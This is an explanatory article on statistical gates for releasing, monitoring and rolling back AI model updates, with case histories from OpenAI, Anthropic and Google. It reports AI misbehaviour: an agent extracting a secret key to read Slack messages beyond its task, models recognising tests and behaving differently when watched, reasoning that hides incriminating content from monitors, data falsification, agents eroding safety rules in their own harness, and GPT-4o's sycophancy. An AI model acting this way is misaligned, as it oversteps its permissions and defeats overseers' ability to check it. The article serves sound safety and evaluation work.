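Astra received 53% fewer severe flags than Sol. If the flags are independent, Astra's true rate is at most about two-thirds of Sol's (an approximate one-sided 95% bound), so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The absence of level 4 flags is weaker evidence because, by the rule of three, zero events in 54,218 tasks cannot exclude a true rate of about one in 18,000.

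Astra drew more flags than Sol in one category, searching for credentials (the passwords and keys that give access to other systems). In one severe case, an employee had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Astra would easily meet a limit on total flags but might fail a separate limit on credential searching.

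The simulation covered only one turn per task, so it could miss problems that build up over a long exchange. When OpenAI asked a model to tell the real turn from Astra's simulated one, the model chose wrong 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI treats the results mainly as evidence about use inside the company, because customers' tasks differ from those of its employees.

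### False signals

A measured change between versions can come from the test itself. Random variation between runs usually makes a comparison noisier without favouring either version, but it becomes a bias if the developer treats the versions differently. Suppose both versions fail a prompt 10% of the time, and the developer added the prompt to the suite because the incumbent once failed it. If the developer compares the candidate with that saved failure, there is a 90% chance that the candidate will seem to have fixed the fault. Prompts saved because the incumbent succeeded make an equally good candidate look worse. The developer can remove this bias by rerunning both versions.

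Rerunning does not help when the prompts exploit a real weakness of the incumbent. Some of OpenAI's jailbreak tests consist of prompts designed to defeat its earlier models, and OpenAI notes that those models should therefore be expected to score lower. Such a test can show that the candidate has fixed old weaknesses, but it is poor evidence that there are no new ones.

Changing the grader between evaluations can bias the comparison towards either version. If a developer graded the incumbent in March and used a stricter grader for the candidate in June, the added strictness would look like a regression. Zeloni and colleagues warn that providers may change models served over the internet without notice, and they require a new check of the grader whenever its version changes. They also tested how well two OpenAI models could judge whether an answer was supported by its documents. Given one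 supported and one unsupported answer, GPT-4o would score the supported one higher about 78% of the time. The cheaper GPT-4.1 nano would do so only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, even though its output was well formed and its explanations were plausible.

Graders may also reward irrelevant differences between versions. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 58.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.6. Terra's answers were about 30% longer, and after OpenAI adjusted the scores for length, both models scored 57.0.

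The Codex comparison may be biased in this way. Its monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. If the monitor therefore missed a larger share of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's, the true reduction is smaller than 53%. The bias is probably smaller for the most destructive actions, because OpenAI expects a monitor to recognise many of them without the reasoning.

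Test prompts that a model saw in training inflate its score. The candidate usually benefits more than the incumbent, because its training data is newer and more likely to include published tests. Suppose C had seen 100 of 1,000 office tasks and completed all 100 instead of its usual 74%. Its score would rise by 2.6 points, enough to hide a loss of that size on unfamiliar tasks. The developer can avoid this by writing test prompts after training ends, as OpenAI did for several of Astra's alignment tests.

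Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In the study by Williams and colleagues, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the runs in every group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is, and a comparison between versions will favour the one that does this more.

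Astra appears to recognise tests more often than Sol. When OpenAI excluded every Codex task on which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. That is reassuring, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found awareness of being tested in 41.1% of its Astra samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one scenario, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo says low rates like this are not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

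Testing can also make a model look worse than it would be in real use, because a model that believes its surroundings are fake may act carelessly. Astra may have done so in the UK institute's simulation, where it often considered that its surroundings might be fake. The institute was still investigating whether this affected its actions.

### From a few users to all of them

In a limited release, the developer first gives the candidate to a small "canary" group. This exposes the candidate to real tools, files and servers while few people can be harmed. The group must be large enough to reveal rare faults. By the rule of three, a fault that affects one request in 1,000 has about a 95% chance of occurring at least once in 3,000 requests, and someone still has to notice it.

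A live comparison is an online experiment like Spotify's, with the candidate and the incumbent running over the same period. Comparing this month's candidate with last month's incumbent would be less reliable, because people's requests change. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than it did between one model and the next. (Changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this.)

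Live comparisons are good at measuring what users do and prefer, but they are less suited to detecting faults that users enjoy, such as the flattery in the GPT-4o update. To check whether the assistant reports honestly, the developer would have to compare a sample of its claims with its logs.

### Looking at the results every day

Once everyone has the candidate, the developer will want to keep checking it. Suppose people check a sample of the office assistant's reports each day and raise an alarm if that day's results are significantly bad at the 5% level. Even if nothing is wrong, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is

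1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%.

Pooling all the data collected so far reduces the risk of false alarms from repeated checks but doesn't eliminate it. The pooled estimate still fluctuates by chance, and each check is another opportunity to mistake a fluctuation for a regression. If the checks continued forever, a false alarm would be certain.

Sequential tests allow for this. One kind uses the betting method that Zhou and colleagues applied to release decisions. Suppose the incumbent misreported its actions in 5% of cases and the developer wants to know if the rate has risen to about 10%. The developer starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and updates it after every checked report:

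- after a false report, multiply the stake by 0.10 / 0.05 = 2;
- after an honest report, multiply it by 0.90 / 0.95 ≈ 0.947.

If the true rate is still 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1, so the bet is fair. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the chance of repeated fair bets ever multiplying the starting stake by 20 is at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore check the stake after every report, for as long as it likes, and raise an alarm when the stake reaches 20, with a total false-alarm chance of at most 5%.

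After 100 reports, 5 of them false, the stake is about 0.19. If 10 are false, it is 2¹⁰ × 0.947⁹⁰, or about 7.9, which is suspicious but too low to trigger the alarm. If that rate continues, the stake reaches about 22 after 150 reports, 15 of them false, and triggers the alarm.

This bet would probably miss a smaller rise. It was designed for a rate of 10%, so the stake tends to shrink if the true rate is 6%. The developer can split the stake among several bets, for instance on rates of 6%, 8% and 10%, and add up the results. The guarantee still holds, though detecting a rise to 6% takes much more data.

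The monitor works like a no-detected-harm rule, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence of safety and cannot replace the non-inferiority test before release. During a limited release, the developer can instead bet against the hypothesis that the loss is at least as large as the margin, and give the candidate to more users only when the stake reaches 20.

### Regressions without a new model

An assistant's answers can get worse even when its model hasn't changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure faults that degraded answers from several Claude models in August and September 2025.

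| Fault | Began | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August | Some requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for longer inputs | Routing fix from 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | Rolled back on 2 September |
| Compiler error | Late August | The most probable next word sometimes dropped out of consideration | Rolled back for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September |

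The misrouting at first affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. If it had spoiled half of those, average success would have fallen by 0.4 points. Detecting that drop with 80% power would have taken about 17,400 prompts, assuming a disagreement rate like C's, and the prompts would have had to pass through the faulty routing. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests among its servers made the misrouting much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

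The average also understated the effect on some people. Once a request went to the wrong server, the user's next messages were likely to go there too. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in this period had at least one message misrouted, while others noticed nothing.

Anthropic normally ran benchmarks and safety tests, had engineers make spot checks, and released changes to canary groups first. Its tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that went wrong. Three overlapping faults had different symptoms, so complaints contradicted one another. When complaints surged on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's change. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests, and said it would run quality tests continuously on its live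 systems.

Claude Code got worse again in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces the complaints to a lower default level of reasoning, a caching change that discarded earlier reasoning, and a new instruction to be less wordy. None of these changes affected customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API.

The first change, made on 4 March, deliberately traded quality for speed. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, Anthropic's internal tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks and much shorter delays. Users soon complained that the tool seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. Setting a margin for coding quality in advance would at least have forced the company to say how much worse was acceptable.

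The problem in this episode was real, but some of the public evidence for it was doubtful. According to Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers*, users pointed to a fall in benchmark scores, but researcher Paul Calcraft objected that the scores came from different sets of tests and had changed little where the tests overlapped.

A gate that runs only when the model changes would not have tested any of these changes. The developer should apply the gate to the whole system that users reach, including routing, compilers, default settings and standing instructions. Small changes may need only a short test, followed by monitoring.

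### Rolling back

Rollback means returning users to the previous version. To do this quickly, the developer has to keep that version ready to run, along with its settings and instructions, and decide in advance which findings will trigger a rollback and who can order it.

Rolling back can reasonably require less proof than releasing did, because the developer already knows how the old version behaves. Anthropic could not reproduce the compiler error on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution. A mistaken rollback usually just causes a delay, unless the old version was less safe.

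Restoring an old model helps only if the model is at fault, so it would not have corrected Anthropic's routing. The compiler error reached users after Anthropic removed a workaround that had been hiding this deeper fault. Anthropic had added the workaround in December 2024 for a related problem, and its engineers removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause. A developer that reverses one change among many can likewise end up with a combination that nobody has tested, so restoring a complete earlier version is safer.

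A rollback does not undo what the assistant has already done. If the candidate deleted a customer's files or claimed to have run checks it never ran, the developer has to find the affected customers and tell them, which requires records of which version handled each request.

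## What happens over many successive updates

Suppose the developer of the office assistant releases ten updates, and each one reports its own actions honestly 0.9 points less often than the version before it. Each true decline is within the 1-point margin, so none of the releases breaks the rule.

| Version (invented figures) | Honest reporting (%) | Change from previous version | Change from the start |
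|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 95.0 | | |
| Update 1 | 94.1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Update 2 | 93.2 | −0.9 | −1.8 |
| Update 6 | 89.6 | −0.9 | −5.4 |
| Update 10 | 86.0 | −0.9 | −9.0 |

False reports rise from 50 to 140 per 1,000 tasks. By the sixth update, the assistant is less honest than candidate B, which the same margin ruled out as a single update. This accumulation of small permitted losses is called creep. With a margin of m per update, the total loss can reach T × m after T updates.

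How easily this happens depends on the test. With 2,000 fresh prompts per update and C's disagreement rate, the no-detected-harm rule would pass each of these updates about 97% of the time, and all ten in a row about 72% of the time. The non-inferiority test would pass each one only about 8% of the time, because it requires a measured loss below about 0.2 points. The pass rate is this low because the sample is small. With 280,000 prompts, the test would pass each update 80% of the time, and passing them is correct under the rule.

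Creep also requires that updates tend to weaken the protected behaviour. If each update were as likely to raise honesty as to lower it, the gate would mostly block the declines and honesty would drift upwards. The danger is greatest when training for the developer's goal, such as task success, works against the protected behaviour in every update.

### Bio-creep in medical software

The idea comes from drug trials, where a slightly worse drug can become the standard for testing the next one. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the same problem for software that a company updates under rules agreed with the FDA in advance. They note that companies can profit from changes that don't help patients, for example by extending a patent or making the product harder for competitors to match.

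They therefore call an update acceptable only if it is non-inferior on every measure and better on at least one. For a diagnostic test, the measures might be sensitivity (the share of sick people it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears).

Requiring each update to improve at least one measure does not prevent creep. Suppose one update loses 0.9 points of sensitivity and gains 0.1 points of specificity, and the next gains 0.1 points of sensitivity and loses 0.9 points of specificity. Both are acceptable with a 1-point margin, yet together they lower each measure by 0.8 points. Ten updates alternating in this way would lower each measure by 4 points.

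Feng and colleagues describe two simple policies. One compares every proposed update with the model regulators originally approved, and the other with the model now in use. Both test each proposal at the same error level, however many came before. In simulations, accuracy regularly deteriorated under simple policies that did not control errors over the whole series.

They also designed two policies that do, one limiting the expected number of bad approvals and the other limiting ratios of bad approvals and bad benchmarks. Both draw on alpha-investing, in which a company starts with an allowance of permitted error, uses some on each test and regains some when a test succeeds. In the simulations, these policies made creep much rarer without blocking many more good updates. The simulations assumed that the patients and the source of data never changed, and the guarantees rely on newly collected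 data.

### What each remedy costs

The most direct remedy is to compare every candidate with a fixed reference version, such as the assistant in service on 1 January, as well as with the incumbent. With a 1-point margin, the second update in the table then fails because it is 1.8 points below the starting version.

The developer has to keep the January version running, and the comparison gets noisier as newer models' results differ from that version's more often. Like a floor, a fixed reference on its own would also allow a large loss in one step once honesty had risen, so the developer still has to compare each update with the incumbent.

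The larger problem is lost statistical power. Once the first update has used 0.9 points of the margin, only 0.1 is left. A candidate exactly as honest as the incumbent would then need to be tested on about 280,000 prompts to have an 80% chance of passing, so an update that changed nothing would normally fail.

A cumulative loss budget is more permissive. The developer might allow honesty to fall by 2 points in total over a year of ten updates. Comparing the latest candidate directly with the January version enforces this more precisely than adding up the measured losses from each update, because the errors add up too. With 2,000 fresh prompts per update, the summed losses would have a standard error of 1.5 points. The direct comparison would have a standard error of about 0.7 points, even if the two versions disagreed on 9% of prompts, twice C's rate. A budget enforced this way is a fixed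 reference with a 2-point margin, and it has the same drawback once the budget is nearly used up. Dividing the budget in advance, at 0.2 points per update, stops the first few updates from using it all but requires a very large test for every update.

A long series of updates also gives harmful ones repeated chances to pass by luck, as a search among many candidates does. Dividing the error level among the tests, as Zhang and colleagues do for such a search, caps the chance of any false release in the whole series at 5%. A developer planning ten updates could test each at 0.5%. One who doesn't know how many updates will follow could start at 2.5% and halve the level for each later test, but the tenth test would then need about 10,100 prompts.

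Sharing error levels across updates does not prevent the losses from the ten updates in the table, because each update is truly within the margin and releasing it is not an error. A developer needs a fixed reference or a loss budget to limit how far permitted losses add up, and shared error levels to limit mistaken approvals.

| Rule (candidate exactly as honest as the incumbent) | Prompts for an 80% chance of passing |
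|---|---|
| 1-point margin against the incumbent, 5% error level | 2,800 |
| The same margin, with ten updates sharing the 5% equally | 5,300 |
| 1-point margin against a fixed reference, incumbent already 0.5 points below it | 11,100 |
| 2-point budget divided equally among ten updates | 69,600 |

All these figures use C's disagreement rate of 4.5%, which is optimistic for a comparison with a much older version.

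They also assume that users keep asking for the same kinds of work. Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, points out that the earlier error control fails if the data change over time, as medical data usually do. A fixed reference helps less in that case because the reference model gets worse.

Feng's alternative lets the software decline to make a prediction, for a fixed penalty. The method tries approval strategies ranging from cautious to optimistic and gives more weight to those that have done well on recent data. If the penalty is 0.10 on the scale used for errors and the margin is 0.02, the expected average loss never exceeds 0.12, provided that conditions change gradually. In simulations, the method declined more often when performance kept dropping and approved updates quickly when conditions were stable. The guarantee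 covers an average over time, so a good month can offset a bad one, and it requires someone to establish the right answer for every monitored case.

### How pass and fail reveal the test set

Writing thousands of new prompts for each update is expensive, so developers are tempted to reuse the old ones. This is risky even if the training team never sees the prompts and learns only whether each candidate passed. The team learns from each pass that its latest change suited those particular prompts. If it keeps the changes that pass and drops those that fail, it gradually fits the model to chance features of those prompts.

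Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who does this deliberately. The work came out of the FDA's project with the University of California, San Francisco. The initial model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer raised or lowered the model's weight on one irrelevant variable. If the change passed, the developer kept going in the same direction until a change failed, then moved on to another variable.

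In each simulation, the developer tested 50 changes on the same 100 test cases, each at the 10% level. At least one inferior model passed in 75% of the simulations. The tests indicated that the model's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks positive cases above negative ones, had risen by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

The first step in the remedy is to limit feedback to pass or fail. The developer can then count all the candidates that could result from any sequence of passes and failures, much as Renggli and colleagues did for 32 models, and divide the error level among those candidates. Over T tests there are 2ᵀ − 1 possible candidates, with one for the first test, two for the second, four for the third, and so on.

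Ten updates of the office assistant give 1,023 possible candidates. Dividing 5% among them raises the number of prompts for an honesty test from 2,800 to about 10,100, but the same prompts can be used for all ten updates. Using fresh prompts for each update, with the same 5% total, would take about 53,000 prompts. More detailed feedback quickly removes the advantage of reusing prompts. If the gate ran five tests in order and reported the first one failed, each attempt would have six possible outcomes, and ten attempts would have about 12 million possible candidates.

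Feng and colleagues consider equal division too strict, because most of those candidates will never exist and successive versions of a model resemble one another. They propose three improvements:

- After an approval, the error level assigned to that test passes to later tests.
- During a run of failures, the correction takes account of the similarity between successive candidates.
- The developer registers a plan for future updates in advance, and candidates close to the plan need less correction.

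When a developer proposed mostly good updates and 15 tests were run on the same 800 cases, equal division approved an average of two updates, passing on error levels 4.5, allowing for similarity 5, and using a registered plan 5.5. The final model's AUC was 0.80 with the registered plan and 0.75 with equal division. The methods ranked in the same order when the task was to predict dangerously low blood pressure from intensive-care records, but the differences were smaller.

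One drawback is that a team whose candidate fails doesn't learn by how much or on which behaviour, so it has to diagnose the fault on other data. Another is that an unrepresentative test set stays unrepresentative for all ten updates.

### Safeguards that disappear without visible harm

Limits on measured losses cannot stop a series of updates from removing protections that do not affect current measurements. Liu and Long (2026) studied this problem in *Masked Erosion*, using agents that rewrite their own "harness" (the prompts, notes and tool rules around a model) while the model's parameters stay fixed.

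In one of their two environments, AppWorld, an agent carries out tasks in simulated apps using stored login details. Some tasks contain a trap, in which the notes hold another user's working password. Four written safeguards overlap:

- AUTH labels each note with its owner's name.
- VERIFY allows a stored password only if it matches the requester's own.
- PROFILE has the agent check the account after logging in.
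- CAUTION forbids using anyone else's credentials.

So and colleagues measured harm for all 16 combinations of these safeguards, and counted a harness as protected if the agent misused credentials in at most 5% of trap tasks. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the model, AUTH or VERIFY alone was enough to meet that threshold. With no safeguards, the agent misused credentials in 69% of trap tasks.

If AUTH is deleted while VERIFY remains, VERIFY still blocks the harm, so there is almost no new harm to measure. Deletions that left the harness protected caused new harm in only 1.6% of trap tasks, compared with 42.2% for deletions that left it exposed. A typical batch of 40 tasks contained four traps, so a test would detect a deletion that left the harness protected about 6% of the time. Such a deletion still reduces the harness's depth, which is the number of safeguards that someone would have to remove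 before harm exceeded 5%. The full set had a depth of 2.

#### Ten gate rules

The study ran 411 improvement loops under ten gate rules. In 393 of them, each round proposed deleting one randomly chosen safeguard, and the gate accepted or rejected the deletion. In the other 18, a language model rewrote the text freely. Most loops ran for eight rounds. The table shows five of the rules in AppWorld, with six loops per rule.

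| Gate | Keeps the change if | Loops that ended unprotected | Average final depth | Misuse under a weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | The agent solves more tasks | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
| Veto | Greedy passes and the batch's traps show no new harm | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% |
| Audit veto | Greedy passes, and 120 extra runs show no new harm and at most 5% in total | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
| One-deletion check | Greedy passes, and harm stays within 5% after deleting any one remaining safeguard | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% |
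| Paired | A significance test shows that the agent solves more tasks | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

Under a rule that required no loss on either half of the batch and a gain on at least one, 2 of 6 loops ended unprotected. Under a veto that checked only a fifth of the traps, all 3 loops ended unprotected. A rule that used the paired test only for changes labelled as weakening a safeguard kept all four safeguards in all 6 loops. In other loops, So and colleagues tested the remaining two rules, which froze safety text or limited added harm.

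The greedy gate accepted 48% of proposed deletions, mostly through luck, while the paired gate accepted 4%. On fresh tasks, the greedy loops' final harnesses solved 35.8%, compared with 40.0% for the original harness. However, the paired gate would accept a true gain of 7.5 points only 8% of the time, compared with 96% for the greedy gate.

Its protection also weakens over successive updates, because every round adds another test at the 5% level. In a simulation, the chance of losing protection in AppWorld rose to 21% after 64 rounds and 79% after 200. Setting the error levels to sum to a fixed total across rounds kept that chance at zero, to the precision reported, but the chance of accepting a true gain of 27.5 points then fell from 85% in the first round to 4% in the 64th.

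#### When deleting a safeguard really helps

The second environment, OpsSim, simulates clearing out old files and locks. There, So and colleagues limited the agent to three steps, too few to check before deleting something and still finish. DeepSeek solved 30% of harmless tasks with all four safeguards and all of them with none, so removing safeguards now produced a real gain that the paired gate could detect. The paired gate lost protection in 7 of 12 loops, compared with 11 of 12 for the greedy gate. Across both environments, the paired gate accepted 46 of 92 safeguard deletions with a clear expected gain, but only 9 of 292 without one.

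Larger batches made this worse. In another version of OpsSim, So and colleagues set how much task success fell when a safeguard required the agent to ask a file's owner before deleting it. When the drop was 15 percentage points, all six harnesses kept the safeguard under paired gates with 20 tasks per batch, but all six lost it with 40. To pass the test, a changed harness must solve at least five tasks that the old one fails, even if it fails none that the old one solves. Removing the safeguard produces about three such tasks in a batch of 20 and about six in a batch of 40.

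With 120 tasks per batch, the paired gate lost five of six harnesses even with a drop of about 3 points. This result is less reliable because the batches repeated tasks from a pool of 60. Counting each task once would have reversed 4 of the 10 deletions accepted in these larger-batch loops.

A separate limit on harm should help, but the one tested was too loose. An intersection-union gate required a significant gain in success and allowed harm to rise by at most 10 points, and only four of six OpsSim harnesses stayed protected under it. The gate averaged harm over the whole batch, and only about a tenth of the batch were traps, so harm on the traps could rise enormously without exceeding the limit. Measuring harm on the traps separately would have avoided this dilution, but it still would not reveal a deletion that has not yet caused harm.

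#### Why lost depth matters, and what preserves it

One veto loop deleted the safeguards PROFILE, AUTH and CAUTION one after another without detecting new harm. The remaining harness misused credentials in 2.5% of trap runs with DeepSeek, but in 57.5% when So and colleagues switched to the weaker Qwen3-30B. Qwen relied mainly on AUTH to avoid misuse. Harnesses that kept AUTH and at least one other safeguard led to misuse in 2 of 200 runs, while those without AUTH led to it in 89 of 200.

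This is the strongest evidence that lost depth can cause harm, but Qwen solved only about 5% of harmless AppWorld tasks, so few developers would choose it for this work. With two stronger models, the looser gates' harnesses that were still protected under DeepSeek caused misuse only 2.5 percentage points more often than the paired gate's harnesses.

The simplest remedy is to freeze the safety text so that the agent cannot edit it. In four loops with free rewriting, this gave the highest task success of any gate and misuse of 1.9% under Qwen. In three-step OpsSim, freezing only the rule about asking the owner kept all six harnesses protected and lowered task success by 5 points. But freezing requires the developer to know which text matters. One agent left the frozen rules unchanged but added a tip elsewhere that discouraged extra account checks.

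A similar problem appeared with GEPA, an existing program for improving prompts. All three GEPA runs kept the safety rules word for word, but two rewrote the notes to tell the agent to log in with the stored details. With Qwen, the two resulting harnesses led to misuse in 2 and 5 of 40 runs, compared with none of 80 for the original.

The one-deletion check tests directly for lost depth. It, too, protected all six loops in three-step OpsSim, but it lowered task success by 35 points because it kept three safeguards. It counts safeguards regardless of their wording, and it allowed VERIFY to become weaker in all three of its free-rewriting loops.

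So and colleagues registered 177 predictions, of which 113 held, 49 failed, 9 partly held and 6 could not be scored. Of the 14 tests behind the main claims, 7 held. In three of the others, the effect was in the predicted direction but smaller than predicted. In two, it was stronger than predicted, and in the last two, a gate meant to limit harm worked less well than expected. They attributed the AppWorld results to luck after an earlier prediction had failed, so that explanation deserves less credit than the batch-size result, whose direction they predicted before running the loops.

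Most loops forced the gate to consider a deletion every round, so the results do not show how often safeguards disappear in ordinary use. They also do not show that retraining removes overlapping protections in the same way, since a model's parameters contain no labelled rules to delete. The results apply more directly to a developer who trims an assistant's standing instructions over several updates and later changes the underlying model. So and colleagues recommend testing the harness again after any such change.

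### When self-training undoes its own gains

Repeatedly retraining a model's parameters can fail more abruptly. In self-training, a model produces answers, a program checks them, and training makes answers like the successful ones more likely. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model this way on programming problems. The share it solved on the first attempt rose from 25% to 81% within 50 training steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200, although neither the problems nor the goal had changed.

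That was a single run. In repeated experiments with ten successive rounds of 20 steps, scores typically peaked and then fell by about 17 points within a round. The lasting damage is harder to judge because Lin's figures conflict. After five rounds, the model scored 12.3% on one evaluation, down from 25.0% before training, but 41.5% on another that used Python problems.

Saving earlier versions made a large difference. After twenty more steps, the version from step 50 solved 81% of problems, while the version from step 150 solved none.

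Lin also describes the slower danger of creep in capabilities that nobody tracks. If each accepted round costs an average of μ points on such a capability, the expected loss after T rounds is μT. The proposed gate would choose the training strategy with the largest expected gain on the target, provided that

P(loss on capability j > ε) ≤ α for every protected capability j.

This is a constrained rule, but the main experiments used a much simpler gate. It compared only the target score at the end of a round with that score's peak during the round, so it could detect a collapse in Python programming but not a loss in anything else.

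The simple gate, together with a memory of earlier rounds, raised the final score of a 3-billion-parameter model from 4.9% to 9.5%, averaged over five runs. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the change from 11.8% to 13.8% could easily have been due to chance. Stopping each round soon after the step where the previous round peaked did better, at 22.2% over three runs. In three exploratory runs, Lin added a second capability, C++ programming, to the gate. These runs averaged 15.1%, but the confidence interval, from 6.0% to 21.3%, was too wide to show whether this addition helped.

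## How developers have released, withdrawn and withheld updates

No maker of a widely used assistant appears to have published its complete rules for deciding whether to release an update. Outsiders have to infer them from what the company measured, what got worse and what it decided. The last column of this table gives a rule that would have led to the same decision, though other rules might have too.

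| Update | What got worse | Decision | Rule it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Flattery, which no release test measured | Released, then withdrawn | Weighted score |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, spring 2025 | Automated safety scores | Released | Weighted score |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Keeping to what the user intended | Released | Weighted score, or limits with a wide margin |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Ease of monitoring | Released with extra safeguards | Fixed safety condition, then a weighing of gains and losses |
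| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Staying within scope, honest reporting | Withheld | Constrained rule |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Mentioning known obstacles, resisting jailbreaks | Released after a partial repair | Unclear |

### Users liked it, testers had doubts

When OpenAI reviewed the GPT-4o update in April 2025, only some of its tests could stop a release. Safety evaluations could stop one, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its evaluations of deception and invented facts mainly to track progress. Staff experts also spent time talking to each new model, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks", and a small share of users tried it in a live comparison.

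The update did well on the offline evaluations, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone than about sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI's behaviour specification discouraged sycophancy, but no evaluation in the release process tracked it. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

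The live comparison was a weaker check than it seemed. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the finished model. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The live comparison measured much the same thing as the new signal, namely whether users liked the answers, so a model that had learned to please them was likely to pass.

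OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong, and that night they changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. The full rollback started on Monday and took about 24 hours.

The company then promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a release, even if the evidence came only from indirect measurements or testers' impressions and live comparisons looked good. Testers' impressions can therefore block a release, but the company didn't specify how strong they have to be. Delaying GPT-4o to test for the suspected fault might still not have caught its flattery, because testers who were thinking about tone might have written tests for tone rather than flattery.

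### Two releases with known losses

Unlike OpenAI in the GPT-4o case, Google had measured its model's loss when it introduced Gemini 2.5 Flash in spring 2025. It reported that the model did 4.1% worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash on automated safety tests with text prompts and 9.6% worse on tests with images. Google attributed this partly to false alarms by the automated graders. It also said the new model followed instructions more faithfully, including some it should have refused.

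False alarms explain a difference between versions only if the grader makes more of them on the new model's answers. People could check this by regrading a sample of the cases where the two versions differ. In its explanation about instructions, Google admits that a gain on one measure came with a loss on another. It evidently considered the result acceptable, but it stated no limit on the loss.

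OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-5.6. It reported in the system card that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. It released the model about a year after promising to treat behaviour problems as blocking. The release is consistent with that promise if the promise allowed small losses, or if the company thought that other safeguards made up for the loss. OpenAI did not publish a margin, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

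### Conditions that ignore the incumbent

OpenAI's most detailed published release rules, in its Preparedness Framework, concern severe harm. They define levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level requires, so they differ in form from a non-inferiority test. The April 2025 version of the framework was still in use in October 2026, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026).

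In cybersecurity the framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. As OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them, with no human help, or
- it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

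Reaching the threshold does not forbid a release. In simplified form, the rule for each category of risk is

release only if (capability is below the threshold) or (safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm).

This formula doesn't include the incumbent, so a candidate can meet the condition even if it is less safe than the model it replaces. A candidate that is safer than the incumbent can also fail, if the incumbent's own safeguards were too weak. The condition works like the floors described earlier, except that a gain in ability can trigger it. The capability tiers in the EU's Code of Practice work in much the same way.

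GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level. Once the company judged that Astra might reach the threshold, it strengthened its controls and paused work that did not comply with them. A non-inferiority test places the burden of proof in the same way, by treating a new model as unacceptably worse until evidence shows otherwise. OpenAI later confirmed the classification with benchmarks and expert assessments. Because one of the benchmarks might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently.

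The framework also requires safeguards while a Critical model is still in development, and Help Net Security reports that further development should halt until the company has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it built and tested these safeguards. At launch, it restricted the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and warned that the added checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI gave up some benefit to meet a safety condition, as a constrained rule requires.

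Words such as "many", "well-defended" and "sufficiently" leave so much to judgement that two careful reviewers could disagree about whether a model had crossed a threshold, and the framework gives no error rate for the decision. In May 2026 OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework that covers its duties under California law and the EU Code, but it says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). The Preparedness Framework's thresholds and safeguards would not have caught the flattery in GPT-4o.

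OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out checks for each stage. Researchers contain models during training, test their alignment and watch them closely in internal use, then protect against misuse and misbehaviour once the public has access. The early checks protect people outside the company as well as its users.

### How GPT-6 Astra compared with its predecessor

Alongside the fixed conditions, OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on many behaviours. The table gives some results from OpenAI's system card. Lower is better in every row.

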